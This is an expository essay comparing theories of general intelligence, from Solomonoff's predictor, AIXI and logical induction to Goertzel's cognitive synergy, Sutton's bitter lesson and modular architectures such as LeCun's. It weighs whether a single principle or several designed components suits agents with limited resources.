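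Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026), in *Compositional Objectives*, make this point about a quick approximation of epiplexity that other researchers had proposed as a training goal. They construct two representations with identical scores, but a simple classifier can sort the data perfectly with one and do no better than chance with the other. Their proof does not refute the original definition, because it concerns only the approximation, which depends only on how information is spread across directions. But Finzi and colleagues concede that epiplexity itself has the same limitation, since it counts bits of structure regardless of what they are about.

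### Why a smaller budget can require more patterns

The most important claim for architecture is that an observer with less time may have to learn more. The standard example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. An observer with unlimited time needs only this rule, because it can predict a grid of a million cells a million steps ahead by applying the rule 10¹² times.

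An observer without time to simulate every step must take shortcuts. Some groups of cells, called blocks, never change. Others, called blinkers, alternate between two shapes. A glider is a group of five live cells that reappears every four steps, moved one cell diagonally. If nothing is in its way, it will move 100,000 cells in 400,000 steps, which the observer can work out with one division instead of a simulation. The observer also has to know what happens when gliders hit blocks, blinkers or one another. All of this follows from the rule, but working it out each time would use up the time the shortcuts save. The limited observer therefore needs a longer program that includes a catalogue of objects and collisions.

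Finzi and colleagues define this kind of emergence by comparing a slower and a faster observer. As the grid grows, the difference between their epiplexities must stay roughly constant when both predict one step ahead, but the slower observer's epiplexity must exceed the faster one's by an amount that grows without limit when both predict many steps ahead. They argue that the Game of Life should qualify because larger grids contain more kinds of object worth knowing, but they say they have not proved this and that a proof would probably be difficult.

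Finzi and colleagues offer an experiment instead of a proof. It uses rule 54, whose rows also contain glider-like objects. One group of networks predicted the row 64 steps ahead directly. Another group produced 16 rows on the way, one every four steps. At small budgets the direct networks did better, and their estimated epiplexity rose with more training. Beyond a certain budget the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think the direct networks had been learning ever more objects and collisions, while the step-by-step networks had found the simple rule.

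This fits their account, but they infer what the networks learned from code lengths and do not examine the networks for gliders. Every compute budget in the test is also large enough to simulate the rule easily. The sudden drop therefore shows the budget at which training could find the short program, not the budget needed to run it. That threshold may be more relevant for a real agent, which has to find its programs as well as run them, but it is not the one in the definition.

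The experiment also shows that more compute can either increase or reduce the amount of structure a network learns. With very little compute, a network learns hardly any objects. With more it learns many, and only with more still can it replace them with the rule. Finzi and colleagues call that last stage uncommon. A short program might in principle simulate the physics behind a newspaper article, for example, but no agent will ever have the time to run it. For natural data and realistic budgets, they expect more compute to reveal more structure. Their formula for text implies that ten times the compute raises epiplexity by about 55 per cent when compute is scarce.

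A cleaner experiment shows a predictor learning a method that the program generating its data never used. For each sequence, the program took a random table giving, for each of eight symbols, the probabilities of the symbol that follows it, and generated 512 symbols by looking up those probabilities. The networks saw the table with the entries for some symbols hidden, then predicted the sequence. They had to look up the visible entries and estimate the hidden ones by counting what had followed those symbols so far. When the table was partly hidden, the networks reached the loss that requires both methods, and their estimated epiplexity was higher than when all or none of it was hidden. A single small, three-layer network learned both methods, so the extra method did not require a separately designed part.

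A short program could play perfect chess by searching every continuation to the end of the game, but the search would take an impossible amount of time. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, instead used a network with tens of millions of parameters. The parameter count overstates how much AlphaZero learned, but the rules of chess, which fit in a few hundred bytes, clearly did not give it the judgement it needed to play well in the time available.

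### Betting against every fast trader

A limited observer is also uncertain about facts that follow from what it already knows. Anyone with the definition of pi could in principle compute its 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit, but nobody has the time. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) ask what probabilities an agent should give to claims about such facts before it can prove or disprove them.

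"Logical Induction" describes an imaginary market in mathematical statements. Each day, a theorem-proving program publishes more proved statements, and the market sets a price between 0 and 1 for each statement traded. A share pays 1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false, so the price works as a probability. A trader is a program that decides what to buy and sell on day n in time polynomial in n. Its orders can depend on the day's prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in price cannot make it jump from buying to selling.

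A trader exploits the market if, across all assignments of truth values that the published proofs still allow, its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a market that no polynomial-time trader can exploit. It matches every such trader in the sense that if it kept making an error that a fast program could detect, some trader would make unlimited profit from that error. For example, if the digits of pi look random to all fast traders, the market's price for "this distant digit is a 7" approaches 1/10.

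Garrabrant and colleagues also show how to compute such prices:

1. List all the polynomial-time traders. On day n, run the first n of them.
2. Give each trader several fixed budgets, and scale down any trade that could lose more than the budget allows.
3. Combine all these limited traders into one large trader, with weights that shrink down the list so that their total possible loss stays finite.
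4. Search for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing that day, whatever turns out to be true. The permitted gain halves each day, so the total over all days is at most 1.

Step 4 works because the combined trader's orders change continuously with the price. With a single statement, if the trader would buy at a price of 0 and sell at a price of 1, there must be a price in between at which it would do neither. If it would still buy at 1, it cannot profit, because a share never pays more than 1. A fixed-point theorem extends the argument to many statements at once. If one trader on the list could make unlimited gains, so could the combined trader, because the others can lose only a limited amount. As with a mixture of predictors, the guarantee against each trader depends on that trader's weight.

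The procedure always finishes, but it takes far longer than the traders it has to match. Each trader has its own polynomial time limit, such as n² or n¹⁰⁰ steps, and there is no largest limit. As more traders join, the time needed to run them all outgrows every polynomial. The search for prices adds more time because it may have to check every combination of truth values, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional statement.

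Any market that no polynomial-time trader can exploit must take more than polynomial time to run, whatever algorithm it uses. The proof is a version of Putnam's argument. If a program could compute the market's prices in polynomial time, a trader could use it to bet on the statement "the price of this statement on day n is below ½", which logicians can make precise. The trader would compute the price in advance, buy if it is below ½ and sell otherwise. The statement is true whenever the trader buys and false whenever it sells, so the trader gains at least ½ each time. By waiting for each bet to be settled before placing the next, it keeps its possible loss small while its gains grow without limit.

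## The case for a single principle

The market in *Logical Induction* handles an endless list of traders with one pricing rule. Solomonoff and Hutter had already taken a similar approach. Solomonoff published his ideal predictor in 1964, and Hutter turned it into the agent AIXI in 2000. Their work is the purest form of the view that one principle is enough, because two short formulas define what the agent should do in any computable environment.

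### Predicting with every program

Solomonoff's predictor is a mixture whose pool contains every program. A program of l bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ˡ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The programs must be in a language where no complete program is the beginning of a longer one, because otherwise the weights could add up to more than 1. The predictor gives a string x the probability

ξ(x) = the sum of 2^(−l(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x,

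where l(p) is the length of p. This is the chance that a computer would start by printing x if someone fed it coin tosses instead of a program. To predict the next bit, the predictor compares ξ(x0) with ξ(x1).

Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, presents this as a combination of two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the facts, and Occam's razor favours the simplest. The mixture keeps every program that fits the data but gives the short ones most of the weight.

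Its expected total error is guaranteed to stay finite if the data come from a random source whose probabilities some program of K bits can compute. The error at each step is the squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities, and the expected sum of these errors over an endless run is less than K ln 2 plus a constant. For a 1,000-bit program, that is about 693 plus the constant, however much data arrives, so the gaps must shrink towards zero. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, concluded that sequence prediction, computation aside, "could be viewed as essentially solved".

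### Choosing actions with AIXI

Hutter's agent works in cycles. In cycle k it outputs an action yₖ and receives an input xₖ, which includes a number rₖ, the reward. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible over a lifetime of m cycles. The environment is an unknown program q that reads the actions and writes the inputs. AIXI chooses

yₖ = argmax_{yₖ} Σ_{xₖ} … max_{yₘ} Σ_{xₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(y₁x₁…yₘxₘ),

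where ξ(y₁x₁…yₘxₘ) is the sum of 2^(−l(q)) over all programs q that output x₁…xₘ when given the actions y₁…yₘ. In words:

1. Take every program that would have produced all the inputs so far in response to the actions so far, and weight it by its shortness.
2. For each possible future, add up the rewards and multiply by the combined weight of the programs that would produce it.
3. Work backwards from the last cycle. Where the environment moves, add up the results for all possible inputs. Where the agent moves, take the action with the highest result.

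Suppose two environment programs fit the history, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, or 0.8 and 0.2 when normalised. Under the shorter program, button A gives a reward of 1 and button B gives none. Under the longer one, A gives none and B gives 5. With one cycle left, the expected reward is 0.8 for A and 0.2 × 5 = 1 for B, so AIXI presses B, although B gives no reward under the simpler program.

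With two cycles left, AIXI presses B first. If B gives a reward of 5, AIXI presses it again, and if B gives nothing, AIXI switches to A. The expected total reward of this plan is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8, against 2 for pressing B twice regardless of the first result. Many learning systems need a separate rule for when to explore, but AIXI's exploration follows from the same formula as the rest of its behaviour. Hutter also restates prediction, strategic games, function minimisation and learning from labelled examples as problems for the same agent.

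The guarantee for prediction does not fully carry over to action. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, whereas an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. In 2000 Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal, but in 2015 he and Jan Leike published a counterexample, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes. They chose starting weights that make AIXI assign a high probability to receiving zero reward forever if it departs from a fixed policy. The agent therefore keeps to the policy and never sees evidence that this prediction is wrong.

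Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, still call AIXI "a clean and nearly parameter-free description of general intelligence". "Nearly parameter-free" understates the importance of the starting weights if the choice of weights can stop the agent from learning what it needs to know.

### What a time limit costs

Like Solomonoff's predictor, AIXI is beyond any program to compute. Hutter therefore designed AIXItl, a computable agent that competes only with programs of up to l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. Each of these programs proposes an action and gives itself a rating, which is an estimate of the reward it will go on to collect. Since a program could win by boasting, Hutter admits only those with a proof that they never overrate themselves:

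1. Before the first cycle, write out every string of a chosen length P and check whether it is a valid proof that some program never overrates itself. Keep the programs that have such a proof and are no longer than l bits.
2. In each cycle, run every remaining program for up to t steps. Give a rating of 0 to any that has not finished.
3. Carry out the action that the program with the highest rating proposed.

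Hutter (2003) confirms in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that each cycle takes on the order of t · 2ˡ steps, where l is the maximum program length in bits and t is the maximum number of steps per program. A limit of 100 bits allows programs about as long as a dozen characters of text. If each may take a million steps, a cycle takes about 1.3 × 10³⁶ steps. A machine that performs a billion billion steps per second would need 40 billion years to choose one action. Before the first cycle, the machine must also search for proofs, which takes on the order of P² · 2ᴾ steps for proofs of up to P bits, or about 10³⁰⁷ steps when P is 1,000.

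AIXItl's description is short, because its length grows only with the logarithm of l, t and P. Like Legg's short predictors, AIXItl needs little code but would take impossibly long to run.

Some of AIXItl's weaknesses would remain on a faster machine. It ignores a program that acts well if there is no short proof that the program's ratings are not too high. The highest rating can also pass from one program to another between cycles, so one program has to carry on another's plan. Hutter compares this to taking over someone else's game of chess.

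Faster approximations exist, but they give up the universal pool. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built one that used Context Tree Weighting instead and sampled possible futures rather than checking them all. Their agent learned small games, including noughts and crosses and a simplified Pac-Man. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes practical approximation as a key area of interest, which suggests nobody has settled how to do it.

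### The bitter lesson

Other supporters of a single principle argue from the history of AI. Richard Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looks back over 70 years of research and finds the same four-part story again and again:

1. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program.
2. This always helps in the short term, and it is satisfying to do.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way.
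4. The breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that uses far more computation for search and learning.

A program using deep search beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. About 20 years later, programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves beat the best Go players. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on hand-written knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, trained networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton attributes these results to the falling price of computation. Researchers work as if the computation available to them were fixed, but it grows enormously over a period slightly longer than a typical project.

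*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) estimates that computation per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year. Including rising investment and more efficient algorithms, it puts the growth in effective compute at roughly tenfold a year. If hand-built knowledge gave a program the same advantage as 100 times more compute, cheaper hardware alone would cancel that advantage in about 11 years, and the full growth rate would cancel it in two.

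This argument depends on available computation growing. Sutton writes that if computation were constant, using human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance. For an agent with fixed computation, such as a robot running on its own battery, his reasoning therefore favours building in what its designers know.

Sutton's examples also come from memory rather than controlled comparisons, and some rely more on human design than they seem to. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, judged positions with a large hand-built formula that a grandmaster had helped to tune. Modern vision networks, as he acknowledges, still have convolution built in, so they look for the same features everywhere in an image.

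Even if Sutton's lesson is right, it does not favour a mind with few parts. He calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and wants designers to build in only the methods that can discover those contents. He names two such methods, search and learning. A learner that developed thousands of specialised routines would be consistent with his view, provided that no engineer had written them.

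### One reward, many abilities

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, with Sutton among them, put the single principle in the objective. They argue as follows:

1. An agent with limited memory and computing power receives observations and rewards from its environment, and acts on it.
2. Natural environments are so complex that collecting a lot of reward in them takes many abilities.
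3. Any behaviour that collects the most reward must therefore show those abilities.
4. So one objective is enough to produce them, and they arrive already integrated, because they all serve the same end.

Silver and colleagues give the example of a squirrel that acts only to reduce its hunger. It has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places and mislead thieves. Other goals, such as avoiding pain or surviving for longer, would require many of the same abilities, so they expect the exact choice of reward to matter little. They also conjecture that an agent that learns effectively by trial and error in a rich enough environment would develop general intelligence.

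"Reward is Enough" uses AlphaZero as its main evidence. Earlier Go researchers had worked separately on openings, tactics and endgames, and struggled to combine them. AlphaZero learned all these aspects of play together, and its only reward was +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end of each game. The same method also worked for chess and shogi.

AlphaZero is good evidence that one objective can replace several, at least in a board game. DeepMind used the same method for three games but trained a separate network for each, so the result gives little support to the idea that a single mind can be broad.

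Under this argument, an agent also develops only the abilities its environment rewards. For example, millions of years of reducing hunger have not led squirrels to learn algebra. Silver and colleagues do address limited resources when they discuss knowledge. They note that a person might be born in the Arctic or in Africa, hunt or farm, or go blind or deaf, and that nobody could store in advance the knowledge all these lives require. They conclude that a limited agent has to learn what its own life demands. But they accept that some knowledge must be innate, since a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before reward could teach it to.

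In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), the cognitive scientist Herbert Roitblat objected that Silver and colleagues report only data that fit their hypothesis. He also argued that they overlook the assumptions built into their models, and that the systems would have no intelligence without them. The second objection is fair in the case of AlphaZero, whose programmers gave it the rules of each game, a grid for representing the board and a search procedure. The reward selected among behaviours that these components already made possible.

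Another dispute concerns the reward. Silver and colleagues hold that a single number can represent a weighted combination of several goals. Critics responded in *Scalar reward is not enough*. A single number has at least one practical drawback. If a kitchen robot has learned from one score that combines cleanliness and safety, it may have to relearn much of its behaviour when its owner wants to change the weighting.

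Silver and colleagues leave the question of architecture open, writing that their paper does not go into the nature of the agent, so these objections do not settle it. A hundred hand-designed modules that together earned the most reward would satisfy their hypothesis just as well as a single undivided network.

In April 2025 Silver and Sutton renewed the case in the essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expected learning from human-produced data to reach its limits, and wanted agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. That September, Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that large language models were the wrong place to start, because they imitate people and have no goals of their own in the world. So he does not accept these models, the most successful general-purpose systems of his time, as proof of his view.

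### One system because resources are scarce

The computer scientist Pei Wang defends a single principle on almost the opposite grounds to Hutter's. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he defines intelligence partly as working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has finite memory and speed, new tasks with their own deadlines can arrive at any moment, and it cannot reject information merely because it conflicts with its existing beliefs.

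An ordinary algorithm does not work this way. If it takes three seconds to solve a problem, its user has no answer after two seconds and gets no better answer by waiting for seven. In Wang's view, solving a problem requires computation but no intelligence if someone has a sufficient algorithm and a fast enough computer.

Legg and Hutter called resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that nobody would call an immensely powerful machine unintelligent because it had too much computing power, or call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain is smaller. Wang answered that a theory can idealise away the thing it is about. In his view, systems with limited and unlimited resources have fundamentally different properties, and a limited system need not turn into an unlimited one as its resources grow. The Game of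 Life supports him to some extent, since a fast observer needs a catalogue of gliders and collisions that an unlimited observer does not need.

Wang argues that the shortages are all aspects of one problem, which a designer should solve as a whole, but that researchers usually treat them one at a time. Some give a system a way to forget, others a logic that tolerates incomplete knowledge, and others an algorithm that can stop early.

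His own design, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), expresses every belief in one language and gives each belief two numbers, a frequency and a confidence. Frequency is the share of the evidence that supports the belief. With the usual setting, confidence is n/(n + 1) after n pieces of evidence, so it approaches 1 without reaching it. After nine white swans and one black one, the belief that swans are white has a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 10/11, or about 0.91. One set of rules covers deduction, generalising from examples and guessing at explanations. The system divides processor time among tasks and beliefs according to their priority, and drops the least useful ones when memory runs out. It can give its best answer so far at any moment and revise it later.

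This fits a limited agent far better than AIXI does. But shortages with a common cause may still need different remedies, as the 20-bit frames and the repeating blocks did. NARS also handles a much narrower range of problems than trained neural networks do, so the case for it is still mostly an argument about design.

### The breadth of current models

By autumn 2026 the general-purpose models of the leading AI companies had produced results in fields with little in common. Developers train these models in broadly the same way, first to predict text and then to earn rewards. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the equations of fluid flow, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, draft patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system, and work on finding new uses for existing drugs. Some of the mathematical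 items are only candidate results, and many of the achievements listed took a great deal of computation.

This is the best evidence so far that breadth does not require a separate objective or learning rule for each subject, such as mathematics, programming or biology. Much of the breadth may come from the training data, however, since people had already written about all these subjects. The results also don't show how a trained model divides its work internally. And the drug research on the list used a tournament between several agents rather than a single model.

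*From AGI to ASI*, which Hutter and Legg wrote with colleagues, calls the theory of the ideal agent well understood. It also lists large collectives of agents as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. So two of the best-known theorists of a single principle do not assume that the most powerful system to embody it will be a single agent.

### One rule, many programs

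AIXI has one objective and one rule for using evidence, but DragonGod had good reason to count it as an ensemble. AIXItl is even more clearly an ensemble, because it keeps a library of up to about 2ˡ⁺¹ separate programs and takes each action from one of them. The rule that weighs or selects the programs unifies each system. A real agent can run very few of these programs, so its designer has to choose an architecture by deciding which programs to keep and what work they can share.

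Supporters reply that AIXI sets a standard for practical systems to approach. Solomonoff called his predictor "a kind of 'gold standard'", and a version with limited computing steps approaches the ideal as the limit rises. Sterkenburg, who doubts that this ideal gives engineers any real guidance, cites a dilemma that the philosopher Sven Neth posed in 2023. Supporters say that computable approximations deal with the incomputability, and that the choice of programming language is harmless because the resulting predictors agree in the long run. But two computable approximations need not agree even in the long run, so supporters cannot rely on both answers.

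Some experimental evidence suggests that neural networks share the ideal's bias towards simplicity. Mingard and colleagues (2025) filled small networks with random parameters and recorded which logical functions they computed. Simple functions turned up far more often than complicated ones, roughly in line with Solomonoff's weights when complexity is measured with a standard compression program. Sterkenburg finds this interesting but sees no reason to treat it as an approximation to one universal bias. He would rather ask which kinds of data this particular bias suits, and that seems the more useful question for an agent that cannot learn everything.

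Hutter has never claimed that the formula alone would produce an efficient machine. He describes decrypting a message as easy for AIXI because a short program defines the answer, even though a real computer would take far too long to find it. He also considers the possibility that evolution, with its enormous computing power, has stored information in human genes that no short algorithm could rediscover in a reasonable time.

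Marcus Hutter wrote in 2000 that his theory had reduced AI to "(mere) computational questions". Many of his colleagues believed that intelligence requires combining many methods and much explicit knowledge. Hutter disagreed in theory, because AIXI is simple and seems to serve every need, but he partly agreed in practice. He advised designers to reduce the computation needed by supplying special-purpose algorithms from the start, probably many of them.

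## The case for several designed components

Hutter's practical advice, to supply special-purpose algorithms from the start, is close to the position of Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has been building general-purpose systems since 1997. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2021) regards agents like AIXItl as interesting ideals that nobody could build. He argues that an agent with realistic resources needs several specialised processes that help one another with searches that none of them could finish alone. He calls this cognitive synergy.

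### From limited resources to several memories

Goertzel describes a mind as a system for recognising patterns in itself and in the world. His argument runs as follows:

1. An agent with feasible resources and roughly human goals needs several kinds of memory. He lists six: declarative (facts), procedural (how to do things), sensory, episodic (past events), attentional (what deserves processing time) and intentional (goals).
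2. Each kind of memory needs its own process for forming new patterns, because different kinds of knowledge tend to require different learning algorithms.
3. Each process searches through combinations of what it already has, and the number of combinations often grows too fast for it to finish.
4. Each process must therefore detect when it is stuck and draw on the others, including their unfinished results.
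5. Processes that cooperate in this way achieve far more than the same processes running separately.

The first step depends on human goals as well as on limited resources. Goertzel accepts that specialised algorithms are of little interest to an agent that must do well on average over all computable goals and environments, because in many of those they are slower than brute force. Goertzel and Monroe, in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, add that people are much better at thinking in three dimensions than in seventeen. They suggest that human memory has its particular divisions because people evolved to communicate with others who share their surroundings and can sense and do the same things.

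Everyday experience gives the second step some support. A person can learn a shop's closing time by hearing it once, but needs many attempts to learn to ride a bicycle. This shows that the two kinds of knowledge need different amounts of practice, but it doesn't prove that they need different algorithms.

For the fourth step, Goertzel's designs keep all knowledge in one network of labelled nodes and links. A logic engine, an evolutionary search for programs, a pattern finder and several other processes all read from and write to this network, so each can use the others' results.

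### How one process can rescue another

Suppose a household robot has to get a jar out of a locked cupboard. Its logic engine can apply any of 20 rules at each step, and the solution takes six steps, so it may have to check 20⁶ = 64 million chains of reasoning.

The robot's vision system then detects a key on a hook and records it in the shared memory. If the logic engine uses "the robot has the key" as a halfway point, it can search for one three-step chain to reach the key and another to get from the key to the jar. It then checks at most 2 × 20³ = 16,000 chains, 4,000 times fewer than without the halfway point. Even if the vision system reported 100 objects and the logic engine had to try each as the halfway point, it would check at most 1.6 million chains.

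Learned procedures can shorten the same search. If the robot has practised opening cupboards with keys, the logic engine can treat the last three steps as one. The solution then takes four steps with 21 choices at each, which gives about 194,000 chains.

These numbers show why help with a search can be worth so much, but not that the help must come from a separately designed component. The logic engine needs a good halfway point, and a single network that had learned from many locked cupboards might suggest the key just as well.

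### What the formal model establishes

Goertzel (2018), in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, tries to make the idea exact. For each pattern that a process might bring about next, his definition multiplies four numbers between 0 and 1:

- how far the pattern would advance the agent's goals
- the confidence in that estimate
- the probability that the process can produce the pattern with the resources it has
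- the confidence in that probability

A process's stuckness is 1 minus the score of the best option it can find, where an option's score is the product of four numbers. Before the vision system detects the key, the logic engine's best option might score 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.036, which gives a stuckness of 0.96. With the key as a halfway point, the score might rise to 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.52, and stuckness would fall to 0.48. Even a process with 0.8 for all four numbers has a stuckness of 0.59.

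Goertzel then measures the synergy between two processes by how often exactly one of them is stuck, averaged over different degrees of stuckness. Two copies of the same program score zero, because they always get stuck together. However, two programs that never exchange data can score well. If each is stuck half the time, independently of the other, exactly one is stuck in half of all situations. The index therefore measures how often one process is stuck when the other isn't, not whether either can help the other.

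He offers conjectures about how the processes help each other. One is that processes with high synergy can translate each other's records with little computation, even though the records are not nearly identical. The processes need to differ enough to avoid failing on the same problems, but be similar enough to use each other's unfinished work.

Another conjecture concerns cost. Suppose an agent has concluded that Bob is nice and needs to work out whether he is helpful. It could use logic throughout. It could also translate what it knows into a form that an evolutionary program search can use, run that search, and translate the answer back. Goertzel expects that between synergetic processes it will often be true that

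cost of translating + cost of the other process's search + cost of translating back ≪ cost of continuing alone.

If logic alone would take 1,000 units of computation, each translation 50 and the evolutionary search 200, the detour would cost 300.

The paper states three conjectures and proves no theorem about synergy. Goertzel calls his arguments about synergy in his own design "hand-wavy", and says that nobody had yet systematically tested the synergy between two of its methods for forming concepts. The inequality clearly defines when a detour is worthwhile, but the case for designing several components depends on how often that happens in real problems, which the model does not estimate.

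### Societies, layers and system-wide functions

The best-known earlier version of this view appears in *The Society of Mind* (1986) by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Minsky described a mind as a huge collection of simple agents, none of which is intelligent by itself. When a child builds a tower of blocks, an agent for building activates one that adds a block, which activates others that find, grasp and move the block. He argued that the power of intelligence comes from the diversity of these parts, not from any single principle.

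Minsky's agents can use one another without sharing any knowledge. In one of his examples, he keeps himself awake at work by imagining that a rival is about to solve the same problem. The agent for work sets off anger, and anger suppresses sleep, although the agent for work has no information about how. Goertzel's processes must interact much more closely, because each must be able to continue from another's half-finished results.

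Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, divides the mind by layer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher best known for his work on AI risk, calls intelligence a "supersystem" of interdependent parts, many of which are specialised for internal functions rather than for tasks in the world. His comparison is with the heart, which does not specialise in hunting, but without which a hunter could do nothing at all. He blames much of AI's earlier failure on "physics envy", the hope that one simple process would explain everything. His five levels are:

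- code, or nerve tissue in an animal
- sensory modalities such as vision, which programmers can largely build in
- concepts, which the system must learn from experience
- thoughts, which combine concepts for a single occasion
- deliberation, in which sequences of thoughts solve problems

Yudkowsky argues for the lower levels partly because they reduce how much has to be stored. A program that stored the sum of every pair of 32-bit numbers would need about 18 billion billion entries, while a circuit that works on the individual bits needs only a few rules. He thinks early AI programs had a similar flaw because they stored facts about the world as sentences. Someone who can picture one traveller overtaking another on a road can see which of them is now closer to the destination, without having stored a rule for it.

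Yudkowsky and Goertzel also disagreed about what makes a pattern valuable. Goertzel defined a pattern as a simpler representation of something, while Yudkowsky (2002), in *Patterns and intelligence*, judged patterns by how much computation they save. He pointed out that Deep Blue had to consider vastly more moves per second than Kasparov to play at about the same level. Deep Blue's program was simpler than Kasparov's thinking, but Kasparov's patterns saved far more searching. Yudkowsky's measure suits a limited agent better. But AlphaZero later learned such patterns by training a single network, so an agent can have them without a designer building five levels.

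Yudkowsky later withdrew much of the paper's claim about AI. In the mailing-list post *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, Yudkowsky (2006) still called the paper a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved. But he no longer accepted "complexity" as an explanation unless someone could say what was complex and how, and he remarked that "synergetically", a word from one of his own phrases, was "synonymous with 'magically'". Goertzel's attempt to define stuckness and cost partly answers this kind of complaint, since it at least specifies what one would have to measure.

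In a later essay, *My Naturalistic Awakening*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky wrote that he had believed he was writing about AI while still starting from the human mind. He observed that people who do not understand flight suppose a flying machine needs feathers. The same criticism applies to any list of components drawn from human psychology.

Thórisson and Nivel, in *Holistic Intelligence*, start from limited processing power and memory, as Goertzel does, but draw a different conclusion. In their view, some functions cannot belong to any one component because they affect almost everything a mind does:

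- Attention has to direct the system's limited resources towards its goals and away from distractions.
- Learning has to pick up patterns of interaction between any parts of the system, wherever they are.
- Temporal grounding has to connect the system's internal processing to deadlines in the world, such as reaching the bank before it closes in order to pay the babysitter.

Thórisson and Nivel give the example of a household robot that washes dishes, cooks and plays with the cat. Engineers might build a good module for each job and join the modules together, but the robot would still be dangerous if it could not stop cooking when a child pushed a screwdriver into an electrical socket. They also expect joining modules to become unmanageable as systems grow. They want architectures whose parts are processes that the system creates when a task needs them and later discards. This still requires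 a lot of design, but the designers would build the means of creating parts instead of the parts themselves. Their two-page paper contains no experiment to show that this works better.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a more conventional set of modules in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). There are six:

- Perception estimates the current state of the world.
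- The world model predicts what will happen after a given action.
- The cost module rates how undesirable a predicted state is.
- The actor searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost.
- Short-term memory stores past, current and predicted states with their costs.
- The configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand.

LeCun avoided some of the problems of fixed modules by making nearly all of his design trainable as one system. If the cost is too high, the error signal can pass back through the world model to the actor, which uses it to change its plan. He also proposed a single world model that the configurator adjusts for each task, so that what the agent learns in one task can help in another. He divided the mind by function and tried to keep knowledge of different subjects together, which is nearly the opposite of Minsky's approach.

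Researchers have built parts of the design. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video to predict an abstract summary of what comes next. A version trained further on about 62 hours of robot data could plan simple movements for robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories. For tasks such as picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, the researchers supplied images of the intermediate goals. The configurator is meant to set such goals, but LeCun's paper left open how it could learn to do so. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company, AMI Labs, to continue work on world models.

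### The 2026 arguments

In *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), the independent researcher Jaeho Seol argues that using the same transformer design for text, images and sound is a structural error. He compares the transformer to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory for events, and says the field is using this one part to do the work of many. He thinks mixture-of-experts models don't solve the problem, because their experts all have the same structure. He proposes separate modules for vision, hearing, memory of events, working memory and control, each with its own internal design and a standard interface to the others.

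His evidence from the brain is that regions of the cortex differ in their layers, cell types and connections. This is good evidence that evolution used different structures for different work, but he concedes that structure alone does not show what a region computes. He also describes a 2017 experiment that should make anyone cautious about inferring function from anatomy. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of an old microprocessor with about 3,500 transistors. They found transistors whose removal stopped *Donkey Kong* but not another game, although these transistors did nothing specific to *Donkey Kong*.

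Seol's evidence from AI is that convolutional networks, which have some assumptions about images built into their structure, learned to recognise images well from far less data than later designs needed. This is true, but it supports a claim about efficiency. When Google researchers tested a plain transformer on images in 2020, it did worse than comparable convolutional networks after training on about a million images but overtook them after training on about 300 million. An agent that will never see 300 million images might not learn a pattern at all without built-in structure, so Seol has a reasonable case for some tasks when data is limited. But he has not shown that general intelligence requires his modules, because the transformer made up for its lack of built-in structure with enough data.

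Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026), in *Beyond Monolithic Models*, argue for modular design on software engineering grounds. In a model trained as one piece, changing one function can alter others unpredictably. They give the example of an office assistant that must follow a company's approval rules. If the rules exist only in the model's parameters, a new rule may require retraining and a full round of testing. They propose "symbolic seams", checkpoints between modules where the system passes on data in a declared format, checks it against a numbered set of rules and records the decision. Engineers can then change the rules and retest only the parts next to that checkpoint.

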